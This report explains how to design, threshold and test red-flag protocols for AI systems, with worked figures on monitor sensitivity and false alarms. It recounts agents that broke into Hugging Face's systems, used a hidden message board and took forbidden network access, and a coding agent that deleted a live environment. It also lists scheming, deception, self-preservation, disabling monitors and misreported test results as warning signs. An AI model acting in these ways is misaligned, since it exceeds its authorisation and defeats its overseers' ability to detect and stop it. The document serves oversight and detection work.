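# Red-flag criteria for AI systems: choosing warning signs, acting on them and testing whether they work

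## What a red flag is and what a protocol must do

A red-flag protocol for an AI system lists warning signs and sets out in advance who must do what when one appears. A developer can write one for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), and a hospital can write one for a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. The protocol is meant to get people to examine or stop the system before a failure does serious harm.

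On 27 June 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd network activity by its agents (AI models that act through tools over many steps with little human direction). The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI set out this sequence in its technical report on the incident. Its staff saw the June sign but did not act on it, and they did not see the July breach. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the breach had ended, and that activity was a separate intrusion into its own systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", which covers both the inaction in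 June and the undetected breach in July.

Any protocol can fail in two ways, and the repairs differ. If nobody sees the warning sign, the organisation needs to keep better records or monitor more of the system. If someone sees it and does nothing, the organisation needs to make acting on it an obligation or give someone the authority to act. Extra monitoring won't fix this second failure and may make it worse, because the same people will have more alerts to deal with.

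The split is not always clear. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, divides successful monitoring into having the information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026). OpenAI's staff had the information and noticed it. They traced the activity to agents that were using a software repository as an improvised message board and as a way through the network, but judged that this was no reason to stop the test. Rules written beforehand exist largely to take some of that judgement away from whoever is on call.

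### The terms

A *warning sign* is any observation that suggests a serious failure of the system is more likely than people had thought. Warning signs are common, and most turn out to be false alarms. If radiologists overrule the head-scan program more often this month than last, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to act.

A warning sign becomes a *red flag* when a rule set in advance obliges someone to review the system or intervene. For instance, the hospital might require its clinical safety officer to open a review in any week when radiologists overrule more than 10% of the program's readings. The 10% is the *threshold*, the point at which the sign becomes a flag. A threshold can also be an event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite the World Health Organization's rules on infectious disease, under which a single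 case of smallpox triggers a duty to notify.

Definitions agree that a threshold is set before the measurement is made. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives two reasons for this order. Decisions about safety measures become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds, and some safeguards take so long to build that a developer who waits for the danger to appear will start too late.

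However, a rule written in advance can cover only what its writers foresaw, and OpenAI concluded from its own incident that agents misbehave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A protocol therefore needs more than a list of thresholds. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by having overseers intervene on professional judgement as well as on established criteria or legal provisions. A workable protocol also gives staff a way to report warning signs that are not on any list.

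A *red line* is a behaviour or use that someone has prohibited. The hospital might forbid using the program to send home a patient whose scan no radiologist has read. If someone does this, nobody has to review whether it was acceptable. A high rate of overruled readings is a red flag rather than a red line, because it breaks no prohibition and may have an innocent cause, such as a new scanner. Confusing the two makes staff hesitate to report ambiguous signs, because a report amounts to an accusation, and it weakens prohibitions, because each breach only opens a discussion.

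*Escalation* means passing a flagged case to someone with more authority or information. *Intervention* means changing what the system does or can access, such as by restricting, pausing or withdrawing it. Gaube and colleagues use "intervention" more broadly, to include flagging a case or escalating a decision. The narrower sense is better for judging a protocol, because a case can be escalated several times while the system keeps running unchanged.

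### The five steps

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention did. For a red-flag protocol, it helps to divide this loop more finely, into five steps, because the person who sees a sign often can't act on it. The hospital details below follow their radiology example.

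1. Observe. Radiologists correct the program's readings, and a dashboard adds up the corrections. This step breaks down when the relevant information is hidden, late or scattered across several systems.
2. Compare with the threshold. A person or a program sets the record against the value agreed in advance. Gomez and colleagues ran ten AI incidents through a set of eight escalation criteria and found that this step inherits every gap beneath it. If nobody has defined a harm, nobody can score it, and a harm without a score never crosses a threshold. Nor does a threshold work if it depends on data that nobody holds.
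3. Notify. The flag has to reach a particular person. In late May 2026 a team inside OpenAI had observed an agent using the improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, by the company's own account, the existence of the board was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.
4. Review. Someone who understands the system decides whether the flag is real and how much it matters. In the hospital that is the clinical safety officer, who looks at the pattern of wrong readings and at what they do to patients.
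5. Act. A committee limits the program to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead suspends it and tells the vendor. The person deciding needs permission, skill and willingness, and also an intervention that is available at that moment. Where these are missing, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

A warning sign leads to action only if every step works, so even small failure rates compound. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a sign leads to action about 59% of the time.

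### Leading and lagging signs

A *leading sign* appears before the harm, such as when an agent probes a network it has no reason to access or a program's error rate slowly rises. A *lagging sign* is the harm itself or a trace of it, such as a complaint, an injury or an entry in an incident database.

Lagging signs leave no doubt that something went wrong, but they come too late for the people already harmed, and counts of them are hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites yearly counts of reported AI incidents from Stanford's AI Index: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper treats these as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires a report only when harm is large. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an incident database cannot measure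 risk unless we also know how many systems are in use and what share of their incidents people report. Counts like these could rise because AI systems got worse, because more of them were in use, or because people reported more of the incidents.

Leading signs have the opposite weakness. They come in time, but they may not predict anything. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) tested two structural indicators for fleets of healthcare agents, an "orphan ratio" and a "control drift rate", to see whether each tracked the rate of incidents a month later in a scenario with no governance measures. The correlations were about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none, and just over 0.4 for a small one. For a large organisation they were nearly −0.5, which the paper attributes to incidents levelling off while the indicators kept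 rising. A threshold that gave useful warning in the medium-sized organisation would have misled the large one. These are only three correlations per indicator from one paper, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are a good reason to test an indicator before calling it a leading sign.

Gomez and colleagues propose that a leading sign should oblige someone to act before any harm is visible if three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. For example, a developer may see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, but whatever follows will happen where the developer can't observe it. Yet Gomez and colleagues found that two laws on reporting AI incidents, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, mostly require companies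 to report only after harm has occurred.

A *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, falls between a drifting indicator and a serious incident. It is better evidence than the indicator because it actually happened, and it does less harm than the incident. One of the ten incidents in the study by Gomez and colleagues was a database left exposed on a platform for agents. The exposure did low to moderate harm, but the potential harm, had someone exploited it, was near the top of the scale.

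### Counting what a protocol catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, which means telling a real signal from background noise. Each case either is a failure or is not, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a company's monitor reads 1,000 runs of an agent, and 40 of those runs are failures.

| | Real failure | Harmless | Total |
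|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 (caught) | 48 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 (missed) | 912 (rightly left alone) | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 32 of 80, or 40%.

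People often mix up the last two. In this example only 40% of flags are correct, even though the false-alarm rate is 5%, because harmless runs outnumber failures by 24 to 1. It is a mistake to read a 5% false-alarm rate as meaning that 95% of flags are correct. A reviewer who opens only the flagged cases can see what share of them are real failures, but can't work out the false-alarm rate without also knowing how many harmless runs there were.

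In practice, missed failures are the hardest cell to fill in. A company that reviews only the runs its monitor flags can calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that were real. It can't calculate the sensitivity, because the eight missed runs are among the 920 unflagged runs that nobody has reviewed. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to review unflagged runs, or plant failures on purpose and count how many the monitor flags.

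Two further quantities are not in the table. *Coverage* is the share of the system's activity that the monitoring sees. If the agent made 4,000 runs and the monitor read only 1,000 of them, coverage is 25%. If the other 3,000 runs fail at the same rate, they contain another 120 failures, so the monitor has caught 32 out of 160, and its sensitivity across all runs is 20% rather than 80%. The true figure may be even lower, since the unmonitored runs can easily be the riskier ones. Before July 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused mainly on internal coding work, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in research evaluations.

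*Lead time* is the time between the first flag and the harm. A monitor would produce the same table whether it flagged its 32 failures a day before the harm or an hour after it. The lead time needed depends on the protocol's later steps. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Together, these steps could take an hour, so a flag with 40 minutes of lead time could come too late. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the breach began, so staff had time to act, though stopping that one test might not have prevented the breach.

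That alert also shows that a good score can be worth little. It would count as a catch in the table because the four cells measure only observing and comparing. A flag that someone reads and sets aside scores the same as one that stops the system.

All these measures depend on counting cases. But Gomez and colleagues describe *standing conditions*, which are continuing, low-level harms spread over a large population, with no single event to report. Their main example is psychological harm from long use of chatbots. A threshold of "harm is present" would be crossed every day and would soon become meaningless. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm, much as banks tolerate a baseline of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it.

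### Where the practice came from

Nuclear power, finance and aviation used thresholds of this sort long before AI developers borrowed them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The practice became public in AI in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. A week later METR, a research organisation that had been advising developers on the idea, published a general statement of it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. These documents relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*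 (2024) named this type of commitment an "if-then commitment".

Governments then asked more companies for the same thing. On 21 May 2024, the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. According to the government's press release, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks stating, among other things, when a severe risk would be intolerable. All of this was voluntary, and METR had written at the outset that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 made some of the reporting a legal duty.

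## Choosing the warning signs

A company that has promised to act at a threshold still has to decide what to measure. Measuring everything doesn't work. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and that none of them helped to predict the accident. Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, is also sceptical of short lists of general indicators, such as maintenance backlog, meant for a whole industry. Decades of work on them have brought little progress. She looks instead for signs specific to each system.

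### Working back from a harm

One way to find such signs is to start with a harm and work backwards, asking at each step what would have to happen just before. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation call the resulting diagram a fault tree. They also draw event trees, which run forward from a first mishap to its possible consequences. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers borrow these methods and break each route to harm into separate, measurable steps. For each step, the developer can ask what would be observable, who could see it, and how early.

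*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 accident at Amazon Web Services. A coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers use, causing a 13-hour outage. The table works back from a similar outage. Its steps and timings are plausible guesses, not findings about the Amazon case.

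| Step, starting from the harm | What is observable | Who can see it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose the service | Failed requests | Everyone | Too late |
| The agent deletes the live system | The delete command | Whoever holds the command log | Seconds |
| The agent plans to rebuild instead of repair | A written plan far larger than the task | The engineer who set the task | Minutes |
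| The agent has permission to delete | The list of permissions | The team that grants access | Days or weeks |

Broad permissions are the earliest sign in this example but also the vaguest, since many agents have them and never delete anything. The delete command is unmistakable, but it leaves time only for an automatic block. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed favoured a sign from the middle of the chain, which they call over-thoroughness, where the system does far more than its task requires.

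A tree like this contains only the routes the people who drew it thought of. Leveson starts from the assumptions that make people believe a system is safe, and looks for signs that one of them is no longer true. A presentation from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) summarizes her approach in four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop indicators, and plan what to do. Suppose a company believes its coding agent is safe because an engineer reads every change before it goes live. A run of approvals that each took two seconds is then a warning sign, regardless of what the agent has done.

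The chemical plant at Bhopal in India, which released a deadly gas in 1984, shows why assumptions are worth watching. Its safety depended on a refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. Someone turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. Anyone checking the assumption that the unit was running would have had a warning sign as soon as it was turned off.

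Leveson keeps an assumption on the list if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, even if failure seems unlikely, because estimates of likelihood have a poor record. The assumed failure rate for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but there were two failures in the first 52,000 hours.

### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control

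Campos and colleagues need probabilities because they begin with society's *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it is willing to accept from AI. They prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time. US aviation rules, for instance, accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the figure for AI too, and that until they do, developers should set and document their own.

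Nobody can directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so the method uses two measurable indicators instead. A *key risk indicator* stands in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* stands in for how well a safeguard is working, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get round the model's restrictions. The thresholds are paired, so that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another.

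Campos and colleagues offer one such pair, which they describe as fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, its developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale that rates how hard the model is to steal. This is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (Their sentence speaks of damages "below $500M", but a limit makes sense only for damages above that.)

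They don't give the arithmetic behind the pair. With invented numbers, it could go like this:

1. The harm takes two steps. A criminal group steals the model, and then uses it in an attack that does at least $500 million of damage. The yearly risk is the chance of theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to such an attack.
2. For a model that scores 30%, experts put the chance that a theft leads to such an attack at 2%. Even a 50% chance of theft would keep the yearly risk at 1%.
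3. For a model that scores 60%, they put it at 20%. The chance of theft must now be 5% or less.
4. Level 2 security leaves a 15% chance of theft, which makes the yearly risk 3%. Level 3 leaves a 4% chance, which makes it 0.8%. Level 3 is therefore the minimum.
5. A later model raises the 20% to 40%. Level 3 now gives a yearly risk of 1.6%, so the developer needs stronger security. If it can't get it, Campos and colleagues would have it put development on hold.

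Fixing any two of tolerance, score and security determines the third. A rising score and weakening security are both warning signs, and a developer who watches only the score will miss the second. At least one developer has done little to prepare for monitoring security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave its safety framework 6% for control indicators. The framework promised "rigorous security protocols" for frontier models without defining "rigorous".

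The method's weak point is the experts' estimates. If the 20% in step 3 should have been 50%, level 3 security would leave a yearly risk of 2%, twice the tolerance, and nobody would notice the error. Campos and colleagues suggest using structured expert surveys to choose the tasks and estimate the odds, but they acknowledge that quantifying the link between abilities and risks remains difficult. Leveson's battery example is a reason to treat the result as a rough guide. The method is still good for choosing signs, because developers who use it have to state which safeguard each dangerous ability requires. The pair above covers only theft, so misuse of the model through an ordinary account needs its own pair.

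### Six families of signs

Frontier developers have concentrated on *dangerous abilities*. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria for which to watch. The ability should be part of a plausible route to harm on the order of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. Its description should be precise enough to design a test from, and safeguards against it should be hard enough to need preparation. Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a biological weapon qualifies, but help with fraud may not, because banks could improve their defences after the early cases.

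Karnofsky also wants a "limit eval" for each ability, meaning the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. Developers can then use tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails those tests probably lacks the ability.

*Unauthorised or deceptive behaviour* is harder to put on a list, because a word like "scheming" describes a conclusion drawn from observations. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of a system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and drift. It reports that each has already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products, so the list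 alone isn't enough to decide when to act. The paper's scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 is more useful, because it depends on where and how often the behaviour appears. At level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, there have been several incidents in deployed systems, with a consistent pattern.

A company running one agent needs warning signs it can check against its own logs, such as the agent reporting that all tests passed when the log has no record of them running. Bollinger and colleagues recommend comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does. They rate twelve observable traces for feasibility and value. User-published conversations that show manipulative or non-compliant behaviour score high on both. Activity at a pace no human could sustain ranks last for value because it is easy to mimic. The ratings draw on 14 expert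 interviews, and nobody has validated them against real incidents.

*Failing safeguards* often show up first in routine paperwork. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, points to audits and the procedures for approving changes. Their findings are weak signals that can precede a loss of control. A lack of findings is also a weak signal if nobody carried out the audit, so an overdue audit belongs on the list of warning signs.

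*Falling accuracy and unequal errors* matter most for ordinary deployed tools. NIST's *Manage*, guidance from the US standards agency, warns that a system's performance can shift once it is in use, which it calls drift, and recommends regular monitoring. Average accuracy can hide unequal errors between groups. The Shift Project's *Business Model Red Flags* cites a tool that underestimated the health needs of Black patients, which hospitals and insurers had bought to predict patients' needs. A hospital would see this only if it compared the tool's errors across groups.

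*Complaints and near misses* add reports from people outside the organisation. NIST advises setting up ways for users and affected groups to give feedback while the system is running. Leveson points out, however, that incident reports reveal only the kinds of event that have already happened.

*Organisational signs* concern the people around the system. In TechTarget's *AI ethical red flags businesses must avoid*, Adnan Masood, an AI architect at a consultancy, describes teams that had tuned a model for months but couldn't say who could override it. Another executive describes tools sold as decision support that end up making the decisions because staff stop questioning them. Bollinger and colleagues found that operators also check agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful. A falling rate of overrides could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking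 its output, so someone has to review a sample of cases by hand.

Some organisational signs are present before the system is built. The Shift Project calls it a red flag when a business depends on algorithms that affect people's access to rights and resources, such as credit, jobs or healthcare. In this report's terms, that is only a warning sign and a reason to watch the business more closely from the start.

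### Which signs to keep

These families can easily yield a hundred candidates, and most should go. Five tests help to thin them out.

Whoever watches for a warning sign needs access to the data that would show it. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the cloud services that run large models the most reliable place to detect a runaway agent. They write that people can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but that the cloud providers who can see it are not the ones watching for safety problems. Such traffic is a good warning sign for a cloud provider to use but a poor one for an outside watchdog with no data-sharing agreement.

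A warning sign must appear early enough to leave time for the whole protocol, and it must be specific. "The agent contacted a server that is not on its approved list" is much better than "unusual activity at night", which is useless for a coding agent that works around the clock.

A warning sign must also be hard to explain away. Leveson describes "defensive avoidance", the tendency to rationalise a warning that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's on-call staff had an explanation for the network activity of 27 June, and the test continued. A well-written sign describes a fact, and someone must review the case when that fact is observed, even if there is a good explanation for it.

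The last test is whether the sign leads to an action. Leveson asks that every indicator, and the action attached to it, trace back to an assumption about safety. An audit two years before the Bhopal disaster noted most of the practices that led to it, but the company did not make sure anyone fixed them.

These tests conflict, because signs that appear early tend to be vaguer than those that appear late. A sensible compromise is to match how disruptive the response is to the strength of the sign. Broad permissions might lead only to a ten-minute check of whether the agent needs them, while an attempt to delete a live database should be blocked.

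### Events that always require a report

A few events are better handled without weighing the circumstances. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country normally asks four questions about an outbreak: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO. The text of the rules published by the Council of the EU sets a deadline of 24 hours after the assessment.

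Countries don't have to work through the four questions for smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. The WHO requires them to notify it immediately of a single case of any of these diseases, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs". The flowchart in the rules, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, describes any such case as unusual or unexpected and possibly serious for public health, so two of the four answers are in effect yes before anyone investigates. Countries must always assess cases of a middle group of other dangerous diseases, but don't always have to notify the WHO.

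An AI event should be treated the same way if it is rare, easy to recognise and serious, and if waiting for an investigation would be harmful. Proposed red lines are a good source of candidates. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes prohibited uses, which people must avoid, from prohibited behaviours, which a system must avoid even when a user asks for them. It proposes that a red line should prohibit behaviour that is well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable, and that the prohibition should apply everywhere.

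The group lists nine possible behavioural red lines:

- copying itself
- breaking into computer systems
- advising on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attacking people
- impersonating a human
- defaming real people
- unauthorised surveillance
- disclosing private information
- discriminating

The paper concedes that some warning signs fail its own criteria. For example, whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows, and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination.

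Self-copying and break-ins make good always-report events, because they leave traces in logs and rarely have an innocent explanation. Security testers ask agents to break into machines, so the trigger for break-ins should be access outside the authorised scope. It also seems right to always report when an agent disables the tools for monitoring or stopping it, or when a patient suffers serious harm after staff relied on a wrong output.

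Deception in general does not belong there. Common Dreams reported that researchers who had collected hundreds of incidents found the deception in them largely "low-stakes". If every instance required a report, reviewers would soon stop reading the reports. Discrimination doesn't belong there either, since it usually takes many cases to detect. Both suit the middle group, where someone must always assess what happened.

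An always-report rule requires people to pass the case on, not to shut the system down, so false alarms do fairly little harm. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to any unapproved route through its network, the on-call staff would have had to escalate on 27 June. The test might still have continued, but someone with more authority would have made that decision.

### Failures that nobody listed

A list of warning signs covers only what its writers foresaw. Leveson adds that even visible signs often look like noise before an accident, so people may recognise them only in hindsight.

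Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a system without keeping to a set of known risks, to find what a list of warning signs leaves out. Their example is models that can take in very long documents. Developers had worried about dangerous biology that a model learned in training, but a model that can read many papers may become helpful with material it first sees in use. After a discovery like that, the developer should revise the risk model and its indicators. But testers also have limited time and imagination, and Campos and colleagues give no figures on how many unforeseen failures such testing finds.

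Beside its box of named diseases, the WHO's flowchart also has a box for any event of potential international concern, "including those of unknown causes or sources", and these events go through the four questions. An AI protocol can treat reports of unlisted signs the same way, with a named person who must assess each one. This depends on people's willingness to report, so Campos and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting and a culture in which staff can speak up without fear of retaliation.

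Watching assumptions also helps, because the warning sign will appear even if an assumption fails for a reason nobody foresaw. A company that checks that its agent has no route to the internet doesn't need to have guessed how the agent would find one. The three approaches cover different gaps, so a protocol should use all of them, though some failures will still get through.

### An illustrative list for two systems

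The table applies these ideas to a hospital tool that predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate and to an agent that writes and runs code for a company. The list is illustrative and untested, and it leaves out the numerical cut-offs that some signs would need.

| System | Warning sign | Data source | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool | More patients deteriorate without an alert | Intensive-care transfers matched with the tool's scores | The clinical safety officer reviews the missed cases |
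| Hospital tool | The tool misses more patients in one group than in others | The same records, split by age, sex and ethnicity | A committee restricts its use for that group and tells the vendor |
| Hospital tool | Staff almost never disagree with the tool | Log of alerts and staff responses | Senior doctors assess a sample of patients without seeing the scores |
| Hospital tool | A laboratory changes its units or a data field goes blank | Automatic checks on incoming data | The IT team suspends the scores until it has fixed the data |
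| Hospital tool | A patient suffers serious harm after staff relied on a wrong score | Incident reports from staff and families | Always report: the safety officer opens a review the same day |
| Coding agent | The agent uses a password or key that its task does not need | Access logs | The security team revokes the key and reviews the run |
| Coding agent | The agent tries to delete or overwrite live data | Command log | The software blocks the command until an engineer approves it |
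| Coding agent | The agent's account of its work does not match its commands | The agent's summary compared with the command log | An engineer rechecks its recent changes and limits it to reading files |
| Coding agent | The agent disables monitoring or reaches a network outside its scope | Logs stored where the agent cannot edit them | Always report: the on-call engineer pauses the agent and calls the security lead |
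| Coding agent | In a drill, staff cannot say who may stop the agent | Record of the drill | The head of engineering suspends the agent until someone has that authority |

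## Setting thresholds and estimating their errors

The warning signs for the hospital tool and the coding agent still lack numerical cut-offs. Whoever sets them will have to accept some missed failures and some false alarms, but can estimate how many of each with fairly simple arithmetic.

### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 runs a month and 10 of them are serious failures. If its monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will catch 9 or 10 of the failures in an average month but also flag about 1,000 harmless runs, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real failures.

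1. Of the 10 serious runs, the monitor flags 9.5 on average.
2. Of the 999,990 harmless runs, it flags 0.1%, or about 1,000.
3. Staff receive about 1,010 flags, and 9.5 of them are real. The positive predictive value is 0.94%.

When failures are rare, nearly all the improvement in positive predictive value has to come from fewer false alarms, which is easier to see using odds. Before any flag, the odds that a run is serious are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, which brings them to about 1 to 105. Perfect sensitivity would raise the multiplier only to 1,000, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 9,500.

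Tests of real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores an attacked run higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its flags were correct when attacks made up 2% of runs, and only 0.4% were correct when attacks made up 0.1%. The share of correct flags also depended on the mix of harmless runs. With attacks at 2% of runs, it was 11.7% if the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks.

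A vendor's figure for false flags is therefore of little use without the failure rate in the vendor's test. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were false. Those shares are much lower than 99%, but a company whose agents fail once in 100,000 runs can't expect the same result unless failures were equally rare in the test.

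### Adding a second check

The company could run a second check on the flagged runs before anyone reads them. Suppose this check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 8.55 of the 9.5 real failures and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms, so the positive predictive value rises to about 46%. Overall sensitivity falls from 95% to 85.5%, because a failure now reaches staff only if both the monitor and the second check flag it.

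This calculation assumes that the monitor and the second check err independently. If both read the same text, whatever misled the monitor may also mislead the second check. If the second check let through 20% of the monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, staff would receive 200 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would be about 4%.

Using different data for the two checks makes shared errors less likely. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that fail without any error message. A detector that used the text of each run had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer. When an open model played the customer, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a second text-based check might well have failed with it. A detector that used the agent's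 internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, stayed at about 0.8 with both customers.

Asking another language model whether the run succeeded was a poor second check when Naagarajan and Streif tried it. The model classified 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence scores separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif used only one model and one prompt, but they also cite a test of five models with five prompting strategies in which no combination exceeded 0.65.

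The error rates in these calculations are also estimates, and confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. A monitor with a true rate of 0.1% would still produce no false alarms in 3,000 harmless runs about 5% of the time. So 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm are just enough to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, and 100 are almost no evidence for it. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold at the score that 10% of known good runs exceed. Their main test had only 64 known good runs, so the threshold depended on the six or so with the highest scores.

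### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on the cost of reviewing them and the harm prevented by catching a failure. At $50 per review, reviewing all 1,010 flags costs about $50,500 and finds 9.5 failures, or about $5,300 per failure. The reviews are worth paying for if catching a failure prevents more than $5,300 of harm, even though 99% of the flags are false.

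The second check saves about 990 human reviews, or $49,500, but misses roughly one more failure. It is worth using only if a missed failure costs less than about $52,000. If a missed failure costs $1 million, the company should drop the second check and pay people to read every flag, even though they will see many more false alarms.

A flag is worth raising when the chance of a failure, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the chance that the case is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the threshold is a probability of F / (F + M). For a $50 review, that is about 1 in 20,000 if the failure would cost $1 million and about 1 in 200 if it would cost $10,000. The same sign needs a higher threshold for a more expensive response. If suspending the agent costs $20,000, the company should suspend it only when the chance of a $1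 million failure exceeds about 2%.

Often nobody can estimate how much harm a missed failure would do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to fix a false-alarm budget and choose the threshold that catches the most failures within it. If staff can handle 100 false alarms a month and the system does a million runs a month, the budget is 0.01%. This is practical, but it treats the number of staff as fixed, when it may be better to hire more. An overall budget can also hide a far higher false-alarm rate on one type of task, so the paper suggests that a company may need a separate limit for each type.

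The $50 in this example is probably too low. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* cites research suggesting that repeated false warnings make people trust a monitor less and respond to it less readily, even when a later alarm is real. However, the company pays for the false alarms, while misses may harm customers or strangers, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to set the threshold too high.

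### A graded threshold: the traffic-light test

Many protocols count errors over a period, but chance can make a sound system look faulty or a faulty one look sound. Bank regulators faced this problem with the models that banks use to estimate how much they could lose in a day. Losses should exceed the estimate on only 1% of days. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) counts the days when they do, called exceptions, over about 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone.

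The same numbers work for auditing an AI system. Suppose radiologists recheck 250 randomly chosen readings by the hospital's head-scan program, and the hospital tolerates an error rate of 1%. If each reading has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly k errors:

P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

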